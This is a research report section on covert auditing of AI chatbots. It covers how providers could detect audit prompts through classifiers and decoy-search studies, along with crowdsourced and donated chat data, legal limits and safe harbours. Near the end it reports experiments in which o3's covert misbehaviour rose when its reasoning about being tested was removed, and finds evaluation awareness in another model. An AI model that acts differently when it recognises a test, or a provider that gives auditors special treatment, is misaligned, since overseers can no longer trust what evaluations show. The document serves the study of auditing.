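Prompts by real people can stand out if those people differ from the provider's customers. For *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (October 2026), Suh and Chang trained classifiers to recognise which of seven public collections a conversation came from. The collections include WildChat, conversations that people had chosen to share, and chats by paid workers. After Suh and Chang removed the chatbot's answers and obvious markers, such as the placeholders that some collections use for names, a classifier identified the right collection from the users' messages 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

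They then took pairs of collections and selected conversations so that the two sides matched in topic, user intent, type of follow-up, number of turns and message length. The classifiers were right 79% to 86% of the time before matching and still right 75% to 83% of the time afterwards.

By the earlier formula for a detector's errors, these accuracies mean that the distance V was at least 0.50 to 0.66 even between the matched collections. Auditors usually match prompts on topic and length, which leaves most of this difference in place. Comparing two public collections is not the same as comparing an audit with a provider's traffic, but prompts from WildChat probably differ from a provider's current traffic in similar ways.

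In a comparison of three collections, the classifiers reached 65% accuracy with 1,200 training examples and only 72.5% with a hundred times as many. With just the first message of each conversation, accuracy was 69%. Converting the text to lower case barely changed accuracy, so an auditor can't remove the signature by dropping capital letters.

Simulated users pick up recognisable traits from the conversations they are trained on. Suh and Chang trained simulators on different collections of conversations and gave them identical goals. A classifier trained only on real conversations correctly identified which of two collections a simulator had been trained on 59% to 75% of the time. The choice of collection also changed test results. The same assistant solved 10% to 27% of a set of maths problems, depending on which simulator played the user.

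A classifier can also help match test prompts to real ones. When Suh and Chang selected conversations by similar classifier scores alone, the differences in topic and purpose also shrank, in some cases almost to the level of chance. An auditor could choose prompts this way, but would need a sample of the provider's traffic to match them to, which outsiders rarely have.

### Decoy searches

People who wanted privacy from search engines faced a similar problem much earlier. TrackMeNot, a Firefox add-on, hides a user's real searches by sending invented ones in the background. *TrackMeNot* (2011), a paper on its design, states the goal that a search engine should be unable to tell the two apart. Auditors want the same for their audit queries. The add-on picks up new search terms from results pages, clicks on some results and sends related searches in bursts, as people do.

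In 2010, Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested the add-on TrackMeNot with the searches of 60 people, taken from three months of logs that the internet company AOL had published. They replayed each person's last month of searches while TrackMeNot sent decoys alongside them. They trained standard classifiers on the person's first two months of searches and on a week of decoys from a separate copy of the add-on. On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones.

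If the decoys were audit queries, the detector would catch 99.98% of them but also wrongly flag about 51% of genuine queries. That error rate is far too high for banning users, but not for giving suspected auditors better advice.

The search engine needed no inside knowledge to do this, because anyone can install TrackMeNot and collect its decoys. An AI provider could likewise generate training examples with any audit tool whose code or prompts are public. But Peddinti and Saxena's classifiers depended on each person's own search history. When trained on someone else's history, the classifiers identified none of the real searches of the three people tested. The share of real searches identified also varied widely between people, from less than 10% to all of them.

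Later studies reached similar conclusions with other methods. *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (2012) separated some real searches from decoys by grouping searches with related meanings. *SimAttack* (2016) compared the words in each search with the user's past searches and identified up to 45.3% of the real searches. In *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025), four standard classifiers told decoys from real AOL searches with 72% to 84% accuracy, although the test had only 390 decoys. In *Web Privacy* (2023), Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues conclude that researchers have found successful attacks on every available tool of this kind.

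TrackMeNot takes its search terms from news feeds and web pages, so its decoys are cruder than what a current language model would write. But a search is only a few words long, so it gives a classifier much less information than a message to a chatbot does.

### Why a provider's detector differs from a model's

Claude Opus 4.6 achieved its AUC of 0.89 as a general-purpose model, by reading one transcript and answering a few questions. The shopping experiment suggests that a provider could do better by training a dedicated detector. The provider could also compare suspicious messages with its own traffic instead of a public collection, use its account records, and combine weak evidence across linked queries.

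Cost is unlikely to stop a provider from checking for test prompts. Having a large model answer five questions about every conversation would be expensive, but counting words costs very little. The provider also wouldn't always have to wait for a long conversation, since the first message contains much of the information.

The main difficulty for a detector is choosing how suspicious a query must be before it is flagged. An AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. The table assumes an AUC of 0.89 and normally distributed suspicion scores with equal variance.

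| Ordinary queries wrongly flagged | Audit queries flagged | Wrong flags per million ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 200,000 |
| 1% | 28% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1,000 |

A provider that suspends the accounts it flags would need a threshold like the last one and would miss most audit queries. A provider that instead gives flagged users better answers could use the first threshold.

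The provider would also have to guess what the next audit will look like. Researchers usually train and test a detector on the same kinds of text, but an auditor can change methods without telling anyone. The detector that caught only 4% of the more realistic shoppers had made no errors on the kind it was trained on.

None of these studies tested a provider's own classifier on real audit traffic. OpenAI came closest by comparing simulated conversations with real ChatGPT traffic, but its study involved no trained detector and no queries from outside auditors. A proper test would need the provider's logs and a list of accounts that auditors had used, but auditors who want to keep using those accounts have good reason not to share the list.

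## Crowdsourced prompts and donated chat histories

Real users' accounts already have the history, payment records and devices that auditors struggle to fake. An auditor can pay users to send the audit's questions from their own accounts, or ask them for copies of past conversations.

### Assigned questions

Wang and colleagues had 800 real users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They limited the set to 13 because people in pilot tests had dropped out of longer surveys. A consumer organisation would face a similar limit, so it would need many participants who each ask a few questions.

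These accounts look like those of ordinary users, but their messages can still suggest a test, because a provider can count how many accounts have sent the same one. A single shared message is weak evidence, since popular prompts circulate on social media. But ordinary use could hardly explain 400 accounts all sending the same 13 messages on subjects as unrelated as restaurants, haircuts and medicine.

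The provider also has to notice the audit in time to change its answers. It can't match the first participants' messages to others, because nobody else has sent them yet. An audit that finishes within a day may be over before the provider reacts, though the burst of identical messages will be obvious in the logs afterwards. Spreading the messages over three months avoids the burst but gives the provider longer to spot the repetition and change its later answers. It also makes the answers harder to compare, because the provider may update its model in the meantime. An auditor who spreads out the messages should have renters and homeowners send them on the same days, so that an update affects both groups.

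Rewording involves a similar trade-off. Suppose 200 renters and 200 homeowners take part. If they all use one wording, the provider receives the same text from 400 accounts. With 20 wordings, each assigned to ten renters and ten homeowners, it receives each text from 20 accounts, and with 200 wordings, from two. If one wording makes the chatbot more likely to mention free counselling, it does so for both groups, so the effect mostly cancels out of the comparison. But the auditor can no longer say much about how the chatbot answers any one version of the question. And if a language model wrote the 200 versions, they may be similar enough for the provider to group them by meaning.

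Participants could instead ask in their own words. *RealityTest* found that people's questions vary much more than machine-written ones, so participants' own wording would probably hide the audit best. But renters may describe their debts differently from homeowners, so an auditor who wants to know why renters get worse advice still needs to assign the wording.

### Whether paid participants do the work themselves

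Participants might have a chatbot write their questions, which would bring back the sameness of machine-written prompts. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often people on Prolific get this kind of help. They matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with records of the studies they had completed. They then used a language model to examine any exchanges that took place during a study.

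ChatGPT helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the participants had used it at least once, but 21 people, or 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Excluding those 21 people, the rate was 0.4%.

The team also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, regardless of whether they used AI. About 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help with a study. Others took part in a list experiment, which hides each person's answer to a sensitive question by asking only how many statements on a list are true of them. Some of the lists included a statement about using AI to help with a study. If the average count were 1.50 without that statement and 1.64 with it, the statement would be true of about 14% of people. The survey's actual estimate was also 14%, not significantly different from the direct answers, so there is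 little sign that people were hiding their use of AI.

The 1% figure is reassuring for most audits, but it is an average over more than 127,000 studies. Earlier research found much higher rates on some writing tasks, and composing a question about debt is a writing task. The figure also leaves out other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the donors used more than once a month. Participants risk little pay by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision in studies whose instructions banned AI.

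Sehgal and colleagues knew about those bans because the instructions appeared in the ChatGPT conversations. In an audit of ChatGPT, a participant who pasted the auditor's instructions into the chat would give them to the provider. If one participant in 100 did this, an audit with 400 participants would have a 98% chance of including at least one who did.

Participants who follow an auditor's instructions exactly can test only for what the auditor thought of. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that crowdworkers may not resemble a system's users, and that they carry out set tasks outside their normal use of technology. The paper describes a product team that spent months looking for bias in its image-captioning system but learned only after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

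### Conversations people have already had

People asked the questions in donated conversations for their own purposes, usually before they knew about the study, so there are no audit queries for the provider to recognise.

A donation usually has four steps:

1. The researchers recruit users, explain the risks and obtain consent.
2. Each user asks the company for a copy of their data, through a legal request or an export button, and downloads the archive.
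3. The user leaves out files that identify them, or software removes names and contact details.
4. The user uploads the rest and answers a survey about, for example, their age, gender and use of chatbots.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT archives that contain the user's profile, conversations, uploaded files, ratings of answers and a list of shared chats. The conversation records include the time of each message and the model that answered. Donors had to provide their conversations, did not share their profile, and could choose whether to add the other files. They received $5 for the conversations, $2 for the survey and up to $5 for everything else, so the 300 donations cost at most $3,600 before any recruitment fees. The collection is called InVivoGPT.

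*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* extended this method to four chatbots. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited donors in four countries through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks. These donors used ChatGPT's export button rather than the European legal right of access, so the method can work outside Europe if the company offers such a button.

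| Collection | Donors | Conversations | Chatbots | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InVivoGPT | 300 | About 138,000 | ChatGPT | Prolific; half in the United States, the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France |
| Four-platform collection | 613 | 171,264 | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek | Prolific |
| Four-country collection | 1,252 | 202,590 | ChatGPT | Clickworker; India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan |

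The four-platform collection's ChatGPT data consists of the InVivoGPT data plus data from ten more users, so agreement between the two collections is not independent confirmation.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used the four-country collection to audit ChatGPT's answers on one topic, health. They found 15,555 health conversations, or 7.7% of the total. A Gemini model rated ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, with lower scores for riskier answers, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or less. In each country, between 21% and 26% of these conversations were high-risk.

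When the researchers then gave Gemini a profile of the health-related facts each user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fasting advice, for example, might be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who had mentioned an eating disorder months before. An audit using an account with no chat history could not have found this kind of failure.

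The ratings come from a language model, not a clinician. A long conversation is also more likely to include a low-scoring answer. One researcher read a sample that included 128 high-risk conversations and identified a specific fault in each. That suggests few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many dangerous answers Gemini missed.

Donated data is weaker evidence about causes than an audit that sends the same questions to each model. The high-risk share rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, but this doesn't prove that the newer models gave worse advice, because people may have asked them harder questions. In InVivoGPT, the share of conversations about health was 33% higher with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5.

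### When few donors ask about the topic

A large collection can contain very little on the subject of an audit. As an illustration, suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about what to do with credit card debt. The expected number among N conversations is N × p, where p is the topic's share, so the four-platform collection would have

171,264 × 0.001 ≈ 171.

This share is a plausible guess. About 9.4% of InVivoGPT's conversations were about finance, including tax, credit and investment. If one in 100 of those were about credit card debt, they would make up just under one in 1,000 of all conversations.

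If the chatbots mentioned free counselling in 40% of these conversations, a sample of 171 would give the rate to within about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to contradict a disclosed audit in which the rate was 90%. But if half of the donors were renters and half homeowners, the gap between the groups would have to be about 21 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The 10-point gap in the earlier example would probably be missed.

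The conversations are also unevenly spread across companies. About 144 of the 171 would be with ChatGPT and only nine each with Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. If a topic comes up once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that none of Claude's 9,267 conversations include it is e^(−0.93), or about 40%.

These calculations treat every conversation as independent, which is too optimistic. Donors in the four-country collection had a mean of 162 conversations but a median of 60, so a minority of heavy users supplied much of the data. One person who asked about the same debt twenty times would provide much less information than twenty people who each asked once.

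### Who donates

Most people who agree to donate data never finish. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate but only a third of those succeeded, or roughly a quarter of the whole group. People who trusted researchers were more likely to complete a donation.

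People who donate chatbot histories differ from other users too. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats were more likely than non-donors to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who donates, but the adjustment depends on how accurately the model predicts donation. It could miss people who decline because they are ashamed of their debts, for example, if no survey question captures that shame.

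Researchers also screen donors. InVivoGPT accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, requirements that more than half of the donors in the four-country collection would not have met. That collection is also biased, because all of its donors did paid work online and two-thirds were men.

### Privacy

Removing names doesn't make a chat history anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied 1,057 donors from the same four countries. They deleted every message in which a donor openly stated a personal characteristic such as age or gender, then had a language model guess the donor's country, gender and age group from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It relied heavily on stereotypes and misclassified half of the women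 as men, so donors risk being either exposed or falsely profiled.

Donated chats often contain sensitive information. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations from these donors and rated 3.6% of the conversations a high or extreme privacy risk. Chats may also describe relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

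Auditors rarely have time to read 200,000 conversations, so they use language models to sort and grade them. This creates a conflict between privacy and independence. The InVivoGPT team used GPT-4o so that no company other than OpenAI would receive the chats. But OpenAI's servers also processed the researchers' classification instructions, which could show the company what auditors were looking for. The health study used Gemini so that OpenAI's model would not grade OpenAI's answers, but this meant sharing sensitive conversations with Google. Zaman and Garimella avoided both problems by running an openly available model themselves, though it may grade less accurately than the best commercial models.

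### Exports that come from the provider

The company under audit produces the data export that auditors use as evidence. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating an export as a neutral or complete record of behaviour, because its format and contents differ between companies and can change without notice. In the four-platform collection, the exports recorded different details, and some DeepSeek records lacked the web searches that the chatbot had run. When auditors requested TikTok's records of their sock puppets, most of the likes and follows were missing.

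A dishonest provider could delete or rewrite bad answers before exporting a chat history. This would be riskier than giving testers better answers, because the donor has already seen the original and may have a screenshot, though few people save screenshots of ordinary chats. In the GAO's covert tests, two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and an export made afterwards might well have lacked those parts too.

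InVivoGPT collected fewer than two donations a day over about seven months, so the export requests behind them would hardly stand out among the thousands that OpenAI receives daily. A company that later identified a donor couldn't change the answers that person had already received, but it could treat them differently from then on, which matters if the auditor plans to ask the same people for another donation next year.

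### Recording live use

Software on a participant's computer can record a service's output as it appears, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the provider's export. It can also capture what a platform shows people before they ask for anything.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested whether YouTube's controls let people stop unwanted recommendations. Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers who used a browser extension called RegretsReporter. The extension gave some participants a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube, which worked differently across groups. In one group, pressing it sent YouTube's own "Don't recommend channel" signal. Another group had no extra button. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension recorded each recommendation, the time it appeared and each use of YouTube's own controls.

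Mozilla's *Does this button work?* counts about 568 million videos in total and concludes that the controls are largely ineffective. The study combined a controlled experiment with ordinary behaviour, since volunteers chose their own videos and decided when to complain. A similar extension for chatbots could record people's own questions about debt, although people may ask fewer of them if they know researchers are watching.

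The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, built a desktop application called Citizen Browser to study Facebook. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) explains that more than 1,000 paid participants connected it to their accounts, and that it periodically captured their feeds. The software automatically removed identifying details and deleted the raw data after a month, without anyone having seen it. The Markup's *Launching Citizen Browser* adds that the invitations went to a nationally representative sample of American adults, but that participants needed a computer with Chrome because the application didn't work on phones. The panel therefore left out everyone who used Facebook only on a phone.

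A provider could identify the participants in such a panel in several ways. A website can sometimes detect an extension that adds a button, because the button changes the page. Software that captures a feed on a schedule may load pages at times or in patterns that differ from the participant's own use. If the tool is public, as RegretsReporter was, the provider can install it and study what it does. Published examples can also help a provider find the matching accounts in its logs, as X's lawsuit against Media Matters suggests.

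A company that identified the participants could show them better results or stop the tool from working. Facebook cut off the researchers behind a similar extension, New York University's Ad Observatory, in 2021. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* reports that Facebook also changed its code in a way that temporarily made it hard for Citizen Browser to collect data. Digiday doesn't give Facebook's reason, and the change may have been routine. An auditor can see that a tool has broken but might not notice that participants are getting better results.

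### Resending donated questions

An auditor can combine the two methods by resending questions from donated histories through other accounts. The questions are then realistic, and the auditor can choose who asks them and how often.

The four-platform study did a version of this through the companies' APIs. The team selected 1,000 opening messages from donated ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT had searched the web to answer half of them. The team sent all 1,000 to four newer models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web when answering 140 of them, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Because every model received the same messages, the differences between companies can't come from differences between their users.

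At OpenAI, searches fell from 500 in the original conversations to 140 in the repeats. The repeats used a different model and went through the API instead of the app, with none of the user's history. Hidden instructions can also affect how often a model searches. When the team gave o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478.

Recruited users could come closer to the original conditions by sending the donated questions through the app. In the illustration, the auditor has 171 questions about debt but shouldn't pass any that contain personal information to strangers or another company. About 35% of InVivoGPT's conversations contained personal data, so perhaps 111 questions would remain. If four renters and four homeowners sent each one, the audit would have 444 answers per group. That would be enough to detect the 10-point gap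 if the answers were independent. Each question would come from only eight recruited accounts, compared with 400 when everyone sends the same question.

A donated question becomes an audit query once somebody resends it, and the provider that first answered it could find an exact match if it still has the original in its logs. An auditor can avoid this by sending Claude users' questions to ChatGPT and vice versa, though the two groups may ask about different things. Rewording the questions would also prevent an exact match, but PersonaFactory's rewriting made real messages easier for a trained classifier to recognise.

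Repeating a donated question also leaves out much of what made the original conversation realistic. Removing personal details excludes many of the people whose circumstances matter most. More than half of InVivoGPT's conversations about health, for instance, contained personal data. The donated conversations averaged six exchanges, but only the opening message makes sense without the chatbot's answers. The new sender's account history may not suit the question. The chatbot may also store the borrowed question in its memory, so a volunteer who has never been in debt could later get answers meant for someone who has.

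## Law, terms of service and research ethics

A consumer organisation that wants to ask a chatbot about debt breaks its contract with the provider as soon as it opens forty accounts under invented names. In the United States this is probably not a crime, but the provider can close the accounts and could sue. Some disguises also put other people at risk, including recruited users, data donors and anyone who responds to a persona that seems to be in danger.

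### What the providers' terms forbid

The main rules for American consumers are in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Usage Policy*, Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok.

| Provider | Accounts | Automated use | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accurate and complete registration details | No automatic extraction of data or answers | No "unsolicited safety testing" and no circumventing of safeguards |
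| Anthropic | Correct and complete details; adults only; no multiple accounts "to avoid detection" | Only with an API key or explicit permission | No bypassing of guardrails without prior authorisation |
| Google | No fake accounts | None that violates a site's machine-readable instructions | No adversarial prompting outside Google's own testing programmes |
| SpaceXSI | No fake accounts | No unauthorised bots | No circumventing of safeguards except by an official red team or with written consent |

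None of these companies requires users to explain why they are asking a question. An employee of the consumer organisation could use her own name and payment card, type the debt question by hand and keep the audit secret without giving false details. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing but allows "model evaluation and benchmarking". It defines neither category, so her question about debt could fall under either. The GAO's requests for help with an attack were much more clearly safety tests.

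Anthropic's rule on multiple accounts seems to target people who hide misuse, but its wording could also cover an auditor who opens forty accounts separately so that they can't be linked. Anthropic also forbids customers from using Claude to get around another service's terms, so an auditor who has Claude pose as customers on ChatGPT could break both companies' rules.

Recruited users and data donors break fewer rules because they have real accounts, as long as they don't give the auditor their passwords. Ordinary customers may break the terms too. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, forbid relying on Claude for advice about financial products, which could include a consolidation loan.

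The usual penalty is suspension, but it can affect more than the audit. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations, so one university team's test could affect colleagues who were not involved. Anthropic may also slow or limit a suspected account instead of closing it, which could distort the results if the audit continues.

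Meta's contractors posed as teenagers on rival companies' chatbots and seem to have broken several of those companies' rules. The Next Web reports that all three companies bar this kind of testing. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* reports that Character.AI also prohibits misrepresented personas and has complained of a breach.

Meta called the testing responsible and standard in the industry, and said it does not train its models on such comparisons. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, replied that a long project with accounts posing as children was outside normal practice, and that safety could become an excuse for anticompetitive behaviour. A consumer organisation has a better motive than a competitor, but the same rules on false details apply to both.

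### Whether breaking the terms is a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as either, most sock-puppet audits could be federal crimes. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper set out the five audit designs, challenged the law with three other researchers and a journalism organisation.

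By 2020 the only remaining claim was that of Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University. They planned to post fictitious jobs and applicants on hiring websites and test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked the applicants. They acknowledged that this would violate the sites' terms. The government argued that they faced no real threat of prosecution, but one of its officials testified that a prosecution was not impossible.

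In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules* (2020) quotes two of the judge's reasons: such terms don't give people adequate notice of what would be criminal, and treating violations as crimes would raise the problem of private companies defining criminal law. The court did not decide whether the right to free speech protects audits. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes that the ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

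The Supreme Court interpreted the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled for him six to three, according to Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted parts for a forbidden purpose.

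In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court compared access to a computer to a gate that is either up or down. A legal analysis in Lawfare concludes that breaking terms of service is therefore not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But *Supreme Court Rules Officer's Improper Access to License Plate Record Does Not Violate Computer Crimes Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, points out that the Court left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* raises the same doubt about cease-and-desist letters. An auditor who signs up through the ordinary form is probably safe from prosecution under the CFAA, but one who returns under a new name after a ban faces a greater risk.

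According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Under the same policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. But a later administration could withdraw the policy, and it doesn't stop private companies from suing.

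### Lawsuits and closed accounts

*Sandvig* left website owners free to sue people who break their terms, as the litigation consultancy DisputeSoft points out. A provider would struggle to show much direct loss from 1,000 questions about debt, since answering them might cost a few dollars. It could still ask a court to stop the audit. OpenAI's terms generally require arbitration but exempt such requests. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's losses from a breach, including reasonable legal fees.

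Auditors face larger legal claims over what they publish. X sued Media Matters after advertisers left, and it also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly for collecting posts in breach of X's terms. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case against the Center, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed, and even a successful defence can cost a small organisation more than the audit did.

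A company can also end an audit without going to court. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools.

Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Two days after the closure, a senior official at the commission wrote that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had known all along who ran the project, so being open about an audit doesn't protect it from a company that objects.

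### Access rights in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. A national regulator vets the researchers and sends the request to the company.

The company therefore knows about the study, but much of the data may describe what it did before the request arrived. As with data donation, it can't improve answers it has already given. It could still hand over incomplete records, and it can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

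Whether this right extends to chatbots depends on how the Commission classifies them. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines* (Panigutti, Fano Yela et al., 2025) sets out the law's definitions. An online platform stores information and disseminates it to the public, which a private chat does not do. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. A chatbot that searches the web may fit this second definition, but one that answers only from its training fits it poorly.

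The service must also have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and a formal designation by the Commission. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. If the Commission treated only that feature as a search engine, researchers might get data about answers on debt that used a web search, but no data about ChatGPT's other answers on debt.

Researchers also have a right to data that is already public on designated services. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing this access, partly through terms that forbade scraping. A company's terms can therefore conflict with the law. But this right doesn't cover private chatbot answers.

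Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. The request must state its purpose and reasons, so the provider knows about the evaluation. EU consumer law lets national authorities, but not private consumer organisations, make test purchases under a cover identity, which could include a chatbot subscription.

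### Safe harbours

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for their research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who reveal flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, added proposals for standard flaw reports and a central body that would pass each report to every company whose model might have the same flaw.

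A provider's promise not to suspend researchers' accounts can conflict with disguise, because a test is no longer covert if researchers have to register their accounts with the provider first. To reduce this problem, the 2024 proposal suggests that an independent body could vet the researchers, or that the provider could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. With an appeal, auditors need to identify themselves only if they have already been suspended.

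HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but does not name any company that has adopted the safe harbour.

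Providers have mostly invited particular kinds of testing. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account controls. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are out of scope, though OpenAI periodically runs private programmes on particular harms. Biased debt advice could qualify only under a case-by-case provision for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. Under its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, but an auditor can't rely on an exception that Google hasn't granted.

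### The case for disclosed access

An evaluator who works openly with a provider can run experiments that no customer could. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes one in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Together with OpenAI, it edited the written reasoning of a model called o3. When the researchers removed passages about whether o3 was being tested, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

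This directly measures how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research also reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in what the model wrote. A covert tester who sees only answers would miss nearly all of these signs. Apollo Research has an interest in deeper access because it evaluates models for the leading developers, but these experiments do require such access.

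Disclosed tests are also easier to reproduce. The provider can keep a model version available and supply its exact settings, while a public chatbot may change before anyone checks a covert result. Disclosure also lets evaluators test dangerous requests in an isolated system, and the provider can fix a serious flaw before attackers read about it.

Recent arrangements give some evaluators more independence than the word "disclosed" might suggest. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,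 although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

### The case for covert tests

Covert testers can choose their own questions and publish without the provider's approval. They also test the whole product, not just the model. An embedded assessor who uses a known account to ask about debt learns only how the company treats that account. The assessor might find special treatment by reading the code or the logs, but only if the agreed scope covers them and the company hasn't hidden the relevant system.

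Covert tests can't show why a chatbot gave a particular answer. If it mentions free counselling to renters less often than to homeowners, the cause could be the model, a hidden instruction or the accounts' histories. An insider can look for the cause, and the covert result gives them a reason to look and evidence to check the company's explanation against.

The two kinds of auditor could also work together to estimate how often a provider detects covert audits, which neither can do alone. After an audit, the consumer organisation could give its list of accounts to an embedded assessor, but not to the provider. If the assessor found that the provider's systems had flagged eight of the forty accounts, the organisation would have a first estimate of the detection rate. The assessor would need access to account records and would have to search them without revealing the list. The provider could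 still keep a secret detector out of the records it shared.

### Deceiving companies and deceiving people

Research ethics boards usually accept deception only if a study needs it and the risk to people is small. A chatbot audit can often meet this standard, since typically no person reads the questions and the company loses only some computing and staff time. Wilson and Mislove had approval from their university's board for research of this kind.

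Their plan also shows how protecting people can make an audit easier to detect. To avoid wasting real applicants' time, they planned to state in every fictitious posting that the job wasn't real, but the website's operators could read those statements too. A private chatbot prompt rarely needs such a label, unless the service might pass the conversation to a human adviser.

In a crowdsourced audit, participants take on some of the legal risk. They could lose years of saved chats if their accounts are suspended, and Anthropic's clause on losses applies to individual users. Auditors should explain these risks before people agree to take part, and shouldn't ask them to send prompts that could look like planning a crime.

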